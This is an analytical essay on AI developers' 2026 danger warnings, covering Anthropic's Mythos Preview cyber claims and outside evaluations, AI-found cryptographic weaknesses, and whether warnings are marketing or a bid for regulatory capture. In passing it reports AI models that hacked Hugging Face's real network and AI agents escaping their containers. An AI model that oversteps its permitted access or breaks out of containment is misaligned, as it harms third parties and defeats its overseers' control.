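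Critics at the time objected more to the presentation than to the caution. EFF complained that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran one of the institutes that copied the staged approach, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, justified the release differently, telling the magazine that AI researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work and that OpenAI was creating one. On that view, the release was partly practice, which can be worthwhile even if the model is harmless. But after several practice warnings, the public may take the next warning less seriously.

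### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, a programme to use the model for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to do something the system's owner did not authorise, such as crash the machine or take it over.

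Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. The company warned that other developers would soon have similar abilities, and that some might not be committed to using them safely.

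#### Who got the model

Anthropic named 11 partners: the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the device maker Apple, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The partners include competitors in AI, as well as Nvidia, which is run by Amodei's most prominent critic, Jensen Huang. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

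Partners could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since Anthropic set the price, and they introduced future customers to the product. Even so, they paid for a great deal of defensive work by organisations whose software billions of people use.

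Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It aimed to eventually sell models of the same class widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and suggested that an independent body might be better suited to run such projects in the long term. The company was therefore asking the public to trust it temporarily with a dangerous capability, but it did not claim that only it should ever have one.

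For many of the flaws that nobody had fixed yet, Anthropic published a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text. Nobody can feasibly work out the text from the fingerprint, and changing even one letter of the text produces a different fingerprint. When Anthropic later publishes the details of a flaw, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the company had written the same details by April. A match doesn't establish that the flaw was serious, or how much human help the model had.

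By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, an average of over 200 a day since the launch. The company said that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the slow part of the work. This limits the value of a head start, because a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed is still there when attackers get a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations on 2 June.

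#### Altman's charge

Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Other sceptics complained about the evidence. Marcus quoted one in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" because Anthropic was describing a powerful model that others could not evaluate. This sceptic accepted some of the results, but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and what role people had played.

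Altman's phrase could mean that the fear helped sell the model, or that the fear was exaggerated. The announcement did advertise the model, as any report of such an ability would, so he was right in the first, weaker sense. It is up to people who could test the model to judge whether Anthropic exaggerated.

Altman is not a neutral judge. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, pioneered this kind of announcement with GPT-2, and used it again for Astra about five months after Mythos. He may still be right about Mythos, but if fear-based marketing includes warning of a model's cyber abilities while reserving them for trusted users, OpenAI does it too.

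#### The British government's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

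The institute also ran a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic, averaged 16. The test shows that Mythos Preview can complete the simulated attack but not how reliably, because three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

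The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to their network, but that it was not yet known whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Anthropic's warning about critical infrastructure depends partly on whether the model can successfully attack well-defended systems, although many real organisations are weakly defended.

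#### Epoch AI's review

On 11 June, the research group Epoch AI published the fullest outside review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which assessed the two halves of Anthropic's claim separately.

Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index to measure exploitation and plotted models' scores against their release dates. Scores had risen steadily since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Some people had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI attributed this view to results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which did perform much like GPT-5.5, or from tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

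The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity flaws on public record was above its 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase may reflect a much better model, but the organisations had also just received up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and an older model might have found many of the same ones on that budget.

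Epoch AI gave two reasons to think so. First, a security start-up called AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. Second, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that moves data across the internet. Curl's maintainers had already used other AI tools on the code, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than those tools.

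Partners were more enthusiastic. The browser maker Mozilla judged the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Because both companies had early access and Palo Alto Networks sells security products, curl's maintainers are probably more reliable on how much the model added. Their code is also about the hardest in which to find new flaws.

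Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI concluded that it was a large advance in exploiting them, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Its clearest advantages in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered, which saves defenders a lot of time. The outside evidence supports the claim about exploitation well, and it rules out the idea that the warning was only marketing.

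### How long the restriction lasted

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The release fits the plan Anthropic had described in April, but it was quick given that the company had said it still needed to make progress on those safeguards. Security professionals could apply for fuller access, which Anthropic divided into three tiers in October, moving the Glasswing partners into one of them.

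Rivals took longer to match Mythos Preview than Anthropic's customers took to get a similar model. If AI had followed Epoch AI's trend, a typical leading model would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" on 1 September, just under five months after the April announcement. OpenAI used its own scale, so the rating doesn't prove that the two models were equal, but it suggests that the gap had closed or nearly closed.

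A more worrying sign came in July, when OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The attack hit a real network, not a simulation, and OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. Anthropic's restriction applied only to its own model, so it could not have stopped the attack.

In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies jointly warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A joint warning gives no signatory an advantage over the others, but the AI developers and security firms among them all sell something that a worried organisation might buy. By then, Anthropic's April prediction that such abilities would soon spread had held up well.

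### A danger outsiders could check

The best test of a developer's warning is one that anybody can repeat. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a method for producing the digital signatures that computers use to check, for example, that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand future quantum computers, which could break most of the signature methods now in use. It had survived two years of expert review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other researchers. Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs, with guidance from one researcher who did not specialize in the field.

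HAWK's designers had published a deliberately small version as a challenge. Experts had thought that forging its signatures would take about 2^64 steps, but Anthropic's attack reduced this to about 2^38. The attack took about three hours and 42 minutes on a large server, according to The Hacker News (2026). On the old estimate, the same server would have needed roughly 28,000 years. The versions proposed for real use remained impractical to attack but were much weaker than their designers had intended.

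Others could check Anthropic's result without trusting the company. Anthropic released code that attacks the small version of HAWK, and NIST's own software can confirm whether a forged signature passes. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security firm, reported that an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of Anthropic's post to NIST's public mailing list. The HAWK team withdrew its proposal about 17 hours after the post. The team had already had weeks to check the work, because Anthropic had told it privately in June.

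The flaw was real, but the model's lead over human experts was smaller than two years of failed attempts might suggest. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that Daan van Gent, one of the researchers whose earlier work the attack built on, thought only "one modest step" had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week, though by then it was publicly known that an attack existed.

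Anthropic published a second result that day that was much harder to check. Mythos Preview had made an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far too slow to carry out, so nobody can test it by running it. Mythos Preview took about a week to produce it, and two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic said plainly that neither result affected any system in use, which is unusual in an announcement of this kind and made the claims easier to believe.

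### A danger they could not check

On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers judged it impractical. Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, urged organisations to replace today's encryption sooner than planned, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight large technology companies backed the call. On the same day, the NSA and other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described how the mixed messages confused even security experts. Bitcoin fell sharply and the shares of cybersecurity companies rose sharply.

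In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. These private disclosures were unrelated to the published paper. The companies would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

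There was good reason for the secrecy, since describing the weaknesses might help someone exploit them before organisations could switch to the new standards. But it also left the public with very little information. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, pointed out that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the findings weakened them or broke them completely. Without those details, rumours spread, including claims that large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days. The companies' statement did not even include a hash of the findings, which would have let outsiders confirm later what each company had known in December.

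Some indirect evidence supports the companies. The NSA, which has its own cryptographers and no AI model to sell, took the findings seriously enough to issue a public warning. Anthropic and OpenAI also said they would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, which would be a lot of work if they did not believe in the danger. But this evidence can show only that informed people are worried, not how worried others should be.

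#### The NSA's request

The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relayed the account, which relied on unnamed sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) added that Google had made similar disclosures, to a lesser extent, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused. It also reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some officials feared China might steal the work. The NSA then disputed that it had asked for a pause, as *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December.

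The government agency's request, if the *Times* described it accurately, was closer to an exclusivity claim than anything in the companies' own announcements, because it would have reserved a dangerous line of research for a few approved people. The companies argued against it. In their joint statement, they announced no pause and endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They also pointed out that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". This argument serves companies that want to continue their research, but it is also plausible, since two competitors had found such weaknesses separately.

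### Four announcements compared

| Claim | Restriction | Independent finding | Time until others had the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2, February 2019:** text convincing enough for malicious use | OpenAI held back the full model for nine months | Researchers found the text credible and adaptable to propaganda. OpenAI itself saw no strong evidence of misuse | About six months until Gokaslan and colleagues released a full-size replica |
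| **Mythos Preview, April 2026:** a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws | About 50 partners at first, then about 150 more | Epoch AI found a real jump in exploiting flaws and an unclear gain in finding them. The AI Security Institute saw it complete a simulated attack on an undefended network | Nine weeks until Anthropic sold a similar model with safeguards; just under five months until OpenAI rated Astra "critical" |
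| **HAWK attack, July 2026:** a signature method much weaker than its designers thought | None after publication; Anthropic told the designers in June | An outside cryptographer confirmed the attack within hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day | Days: a human researcher reached similar results that week |
| **Undisclosed weaknesses, December 2026:** flaws in some cryptography now in use | Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access and withheld their methods | None published; the NSA urged a faster change of standards | Unknown: the two companies found weaknesses separately but did not publish the dates |

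## Are AI companies' warnings a sales pitch or a bid to shut out rivals?

Mythos Preview really was good at breaking into computer systems, but a company can give an accurate warning for selfish reasons. The argument over motives intensified in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The companies say they give such warnings because they are alarmed, while critics have explained the warnings as advertising, as a distraction from harms AI already causes, or as an attempt at regulatory capture.

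These explanations predict different things:

- If the warnings are advertising, companies should stress dangers that also make the product look useful, and customers or investors should respond.
- If they are a distraction, people who hear them should worry less about present harms, or legislators should do less about them.
- If they are a bid for capture, companies should support rules that cost competitors more than themselves and resist rules that mainly bind themselves.
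- If they are sincere, the same people should have given them before they had anything to sell, and people with nothing to gain should agree.

More than one explanation can be true. A chief executive may sincerely worry about AI while the sales staff enjoy the publicity and the lobbyists draft a law that suits the company. Proof of the executive's sincerity therefore doesn't rule out self-interest in the lobbying.

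### Danger as proof of power

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was no marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". He argues that because AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative, investors need to believe they are buying something extraordinary, and few things sound more extraordinary than a technology that could end civilisation. He says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not", so his argument holds even if Coxon was sincere.

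The timing gives this charge some support. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing became public on 1 June 2026, nine days before the company urged Congress to require independent safety tests, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), observed that by September Anthropic and OpenAI were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. Congressional elections were also approaching.

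But the summer's attacks by AI agents would also have given a sincere developer reason to speak up in the same months. The listings might explain why the warnings became louder, but not why they began. Serazio himself recalls the earlier open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk and others called for a pause on developing stronger AI systems.

AI companies' advertisements promote the technology's benefits. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The warnings may be meant for investors rather than households, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mentions that Anthropic highlighted the risks in its preliminary prospectus. But investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, which discourages companies from inventing risks but also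 encourages them to list every risk they can think of. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence both for and against the claim that the warnings are a sales pitch.

### Harms that already exist

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were talking about existential risk again while "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today". Her example was military AI, which armed forces already use to kill people. The AP also mentioned mass surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres. Shoker's point is that companies are more comfortable discussing a future catastrophe, for which nobody is yet to blame, than present harms for which they could be sued or regulated. This could be true even if AI might cause extinction.

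Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, similarly complains that science-fiction scenarios give people a place to put their fear without pointing to realistic policies. He is a lawyer in eight copyright cases against AI companies, so he has his own reasons to prefer other topics. He also accepts that AI agents can plausibly hack their way out of their containers, because it has already happened. Such an incident is both a present harm and a small example of what the extinction warnings describe, so present harms and extinction risk do not always compete for attention.

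*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but not detectably less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants worried more about the immediate harms.

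This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction charge, although reading a few headlines in a survey is much less exposure than months of front-page news. Shoker's complaint is also partly about institutions. It is harder for a congressional committee to write two bills at once than for a voter to worry about two things at once, and the experiments did not study committees.

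The companies' proposals are better evidence. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, proposed legal duties for the same four dangers as Amodei's June essay, and surveillance and military use are not among them. But the plan would leave the states free to legislate on everything else, so it would neglect Shoker's concerns but would not stop the states from acting on them.

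### Costs that small firms could not bear

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House adviser on AI until March 2026, has argued on economic grounds that Anthropic's proposed rules would shut out competitors. On 30 November he objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 training operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). At that threshold, rules meant for the most advanced models would also cover less capable ones, and the costs would be hardest to bear for the firms with the least money. In October he had warned that a draft bill from Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

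A rough calculation shows why he said "eventually". Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^25 operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same training costs about $3.5 million after four years. A fixed limit on computing therefore covers more companies over time.

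However, Anthropic's published framework would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that spent $14 million on training would be exempt.

Sacks has a better argument about large challengers. A newcomer that spent just over $1 billion a year on research would be covered even if it had no revenue yet, and any fixed cost would be a greater burden for it than for an established company.

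Sacks would rather rely on product liability. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were themselves the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked, without an approval process that superseded liability (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability costs a careful small firm little in advance, but it works less well against catastrophes. A company with assets of $100 million that causes $1 billion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it would a richer company.

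The critics have interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies. Jensen Huang told Axios that some companies hope for "regulations to their advantage", but his company, Nvidia, would probably sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders have promoted the idea that safety warnings are a paid influence campaign, but acknowledges that well-funded groups do promote the warnings.

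### Alarm before there was anything to sell

The fullest reply to the critics came in October from Scott Alexander, who has blogged about AI risk for many years. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) called all the stories about hidden commercial motives "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

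For the first, he cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. In the group's previous survey, of 2,778 researchers in 2023, 38% to 51% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded.

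Researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects, and worried people may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the results are weak evidence of how large the danger is. They are much better evidence against the claim that companies made the danger up, because the concern is clearly common among people those companies do not employ.

Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest award for their work on deep learning and now campaign about its risks. Alexander slightly overstates their independence, because Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. The third winner, Yann LeCun, is not worried, and runs a $3 billion AI company. Others risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.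 Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. These choices are evidence that the people who left are sincere, but not that the executives who stayed are, because they have not made the same sacrifice.

The evidence for the second reason is strongest for Dario Amodei. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he was working outside technology, he took part in a long debate about how to deal with the risk of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how the idea would help OpenAI raise money and win.

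Sam Altman's early record is less helpful because he warned about AI only three months before he proposed the project that became OpenAI. In February 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Amodei's record makes it very unlikely that he invented the danger to sell shares in 2026. It is much weaker evidence about whether a law he proposes in 2026 is neutral, because he now has a company to protect. He may still believe that AI is dangerous and yet prefer a law that exempts companies like his.

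Warnings have brought the companies trouble. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the summer's incidents with a bill that would ban superintelligence and imprison developers for up to 20 years if they ignored the ban. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's November proposals. EconoTimes noted that the investment firm Wedbush did not expect the proposals to change Anthropic's revenue materially in the near term. In June the Trump administration had already shown its willingness to restrict Anthropic by imposing export controls that forced the company to withdraw public access to its own technology (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

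Still, companies sometimes follow foolish plans. Edison's side, for example, spent years attacking alternating current and lost. Alexander's third reason is also an argument against a deliberate plot, which Serazio's argument does not require.

### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, accepts most of what Alexander says about sincerity. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026), a newsletter on the wave of warnings from AI company staff, he wrote that the warnings were not just marketing hype, but that the staff's belief was no reason for anyone else to share it. A week later, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he granted that Amodei has a conscience and asked why that should entitle him to shape the rules. He pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing,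 and that Amodei's proposals would require competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out.

Karpf's best point is about embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had likened to bank supervisors. Banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators paid that much by the industry's own backers would depend on the people they are checking, while good evaluators paid a fifth as much would apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed. Anthropic's framework offers partial remedies, including pooled funding, a waiting period before evaluators can change jobs, and random assignment of evaluators to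 companies.

Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had already called in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

Critics are right that Anthropic would have to change little to follow the rules it proposes, but this is hard to interpret. A rule based on the safest company's practices always requires the least change from that company, whether it proposed the rule out of concern or self-interest. The parts of a proposal that would change the proposer's own behaviour are better evidence of its motives. In November, for example, Amodei proposed a wait between models, which would delay Anthropic as well as its competitors.

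Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the companies' conduct is harder to defend if their warnings are sincere. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) asks how people can believe they may be less than three years from a technology able to destroy the world and still build it at full speed. He criticises Alexander for defending a plan in which responsible companies build the most dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. He argues that this is in practice the same as the openly nationalistic plan to win the race, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys", which can be sincere and still mistaken.

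### What the companies did about actual bills

A company can support regulation in general without committing to details. It has less room to do so when responding to a specific bill, and the developers' lobbying record is less consistent than their warnings.

Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models. Of the proposals in this dispute, licensing comes closest to the exclusion critics fear, because a company without a licence could not operate. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he was again calling for independent testing before release. If he had been determined to use licensing to put competitors out of business, his position would probably have been more consistent.

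California's SB 1047, in 2024, was the first major test. It would have required safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but only for models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Its costs would have fallen almost entirely on large companies, so it would not have helped them burden smaller rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes that would weaken enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred. After the bill's sponsor accepted several of its changes, Amodei wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though he was not certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it exempted smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

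Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 in September 2025, before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him to treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European commitments instead. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill, since it mostly required the largest developers to do things they already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's review of state and foreign AI rules up to June 2026, found that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice, as SB 53 did, generally became law, while the strictest ones failed.

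That pattern fits what policy specialists feared at the time of SB 1047. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned the industry's power to set the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The specialists were giving informed opinions, not measuring influence, but they described a different danger from Sacks's, in which a company can capture regulation by keeping it weak for everyone, including its competitors.

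The AI industry has also funded both sides of the debate over regulation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that by June some executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were complaining that his improvised controls were worse than anything his predecessor had proposed.

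#### The federal proposals of 2026

OpenAI published a plan for a federal law in June 2026, eight days before Anthropic's framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, found that OpenAI had specified preemption (overriding state laws) far more fully than the thresholds and evaluators the system would depend on. If Congress passed such a plan as written, companies would be freed from state rules immediately but would take on most of their new duties later. The institute also noted that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model's release. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, set out ways for the government to do so.

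Anthropic's private lobbying was less strict than its public framework. On 16 October, Politico reported, citing three people with knowledge of the effort, that the company had been pitching a draft bill to members of Congress (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). The 37-page draft never mentions Anthropic (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026), but a company spokesperson confirmed to Politico that the bill represented the framework's proposals.

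Some of the differences favour the companies. The framework suggested exploring licensing evaluators and assigning them to developers at random, so that developers could not choose a lenient one. The draft lets evaluators certify themselves, and the developer can pay them. The framework offered court approval as one possible check on the government's power to block a model. Under the draft, the government can block a model only with a court's approval, and the judge must consider how the order would harm the developer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. The states would also lose their own laws on frontier AI safety.

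Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, although he preferred the draft's provisions on security and automated AI research. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft had made him "viscerally angry". According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic replied that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported in December that a revised version of the FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place.

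| Proposal | Who would bear most of the cost | Smaller developers | Developers' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** (California, 2024, vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Exempt unless they trained such a model | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave qualified support after amendments |
| **SB 53** (California, 2025, law) | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Exempt from the heavier duties | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted California to accept other commitments instead |
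| **Anthropic's framework** (June 2026) | Developers above 10^25 operations that also have over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Exempt | Anthropic's public proposal |
| **Anthropic's draft bill** (September 2026) | The largest developers | Any firm above 10^25 operations counts as a "frontier developer", but the main duties fall on the largest | Anthropic circulated it, then promised changes |

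Sacks objected that the draft covered too many companies, and Hashim that it required too little of the largest ones. Both could be right, but Hashim's charge is better supported. The main duties would not apply to small firms, while the lenient evaluators and the difficulty of getting a blocking order would help every large developer, including Anthropic's competitors. That looks more like an attempt to gain protection from the government than to shut out rivals. Hashim attributes it to Anthropic's bad experience with the Trump administration. A company that had recently lost public access to its own models might sincerely want rules and also fear the officials who would enforce them.

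### What an antitrust exemption would permit

Companies that want to slow down together face another legal problem, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting the law suspended so that they could "form a cartel". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on permissible safety cooperation in 2024, well before its listing. Felstead, a legal researcher who favours such cooperation, argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may discourage it.

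He lists several kinds, including joint safety tests, reports of accidents and near misses, shared computing power, common standards, and agreements to pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold. Some of this already happens. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have agreed to share information.

A pause is legally harder because it can be profitable even if it does nothing for safety. Suppose two companies each spend $2 billion every six months on a new model, mainly to stop customers from moving to the other. If they agree to skip one model, each saves $2 billion and neither loses customers. Their customers are left with the old models for another six months, probably at higher prices than if the companies had kept competing.

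An exemption could reduce this danger by allowing a pause only when an independent evaluator finds that a model has crossed a published threshold, and by setting a date for the pause to end. It could still forbid agreements about prices or customers, which Felstead treats as separate antitrust concerns. Smaller competitors would need to be free to keep developing models below the threshold, or the pause would preserve the leaders' advantage. Without these conditions, a court would find it very hard to tell a safety agreement from the cartel Sacks described, because in both cases the companies would promise each other to release less.

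## How can observers tell whether a developer's safety claim deserves belief?

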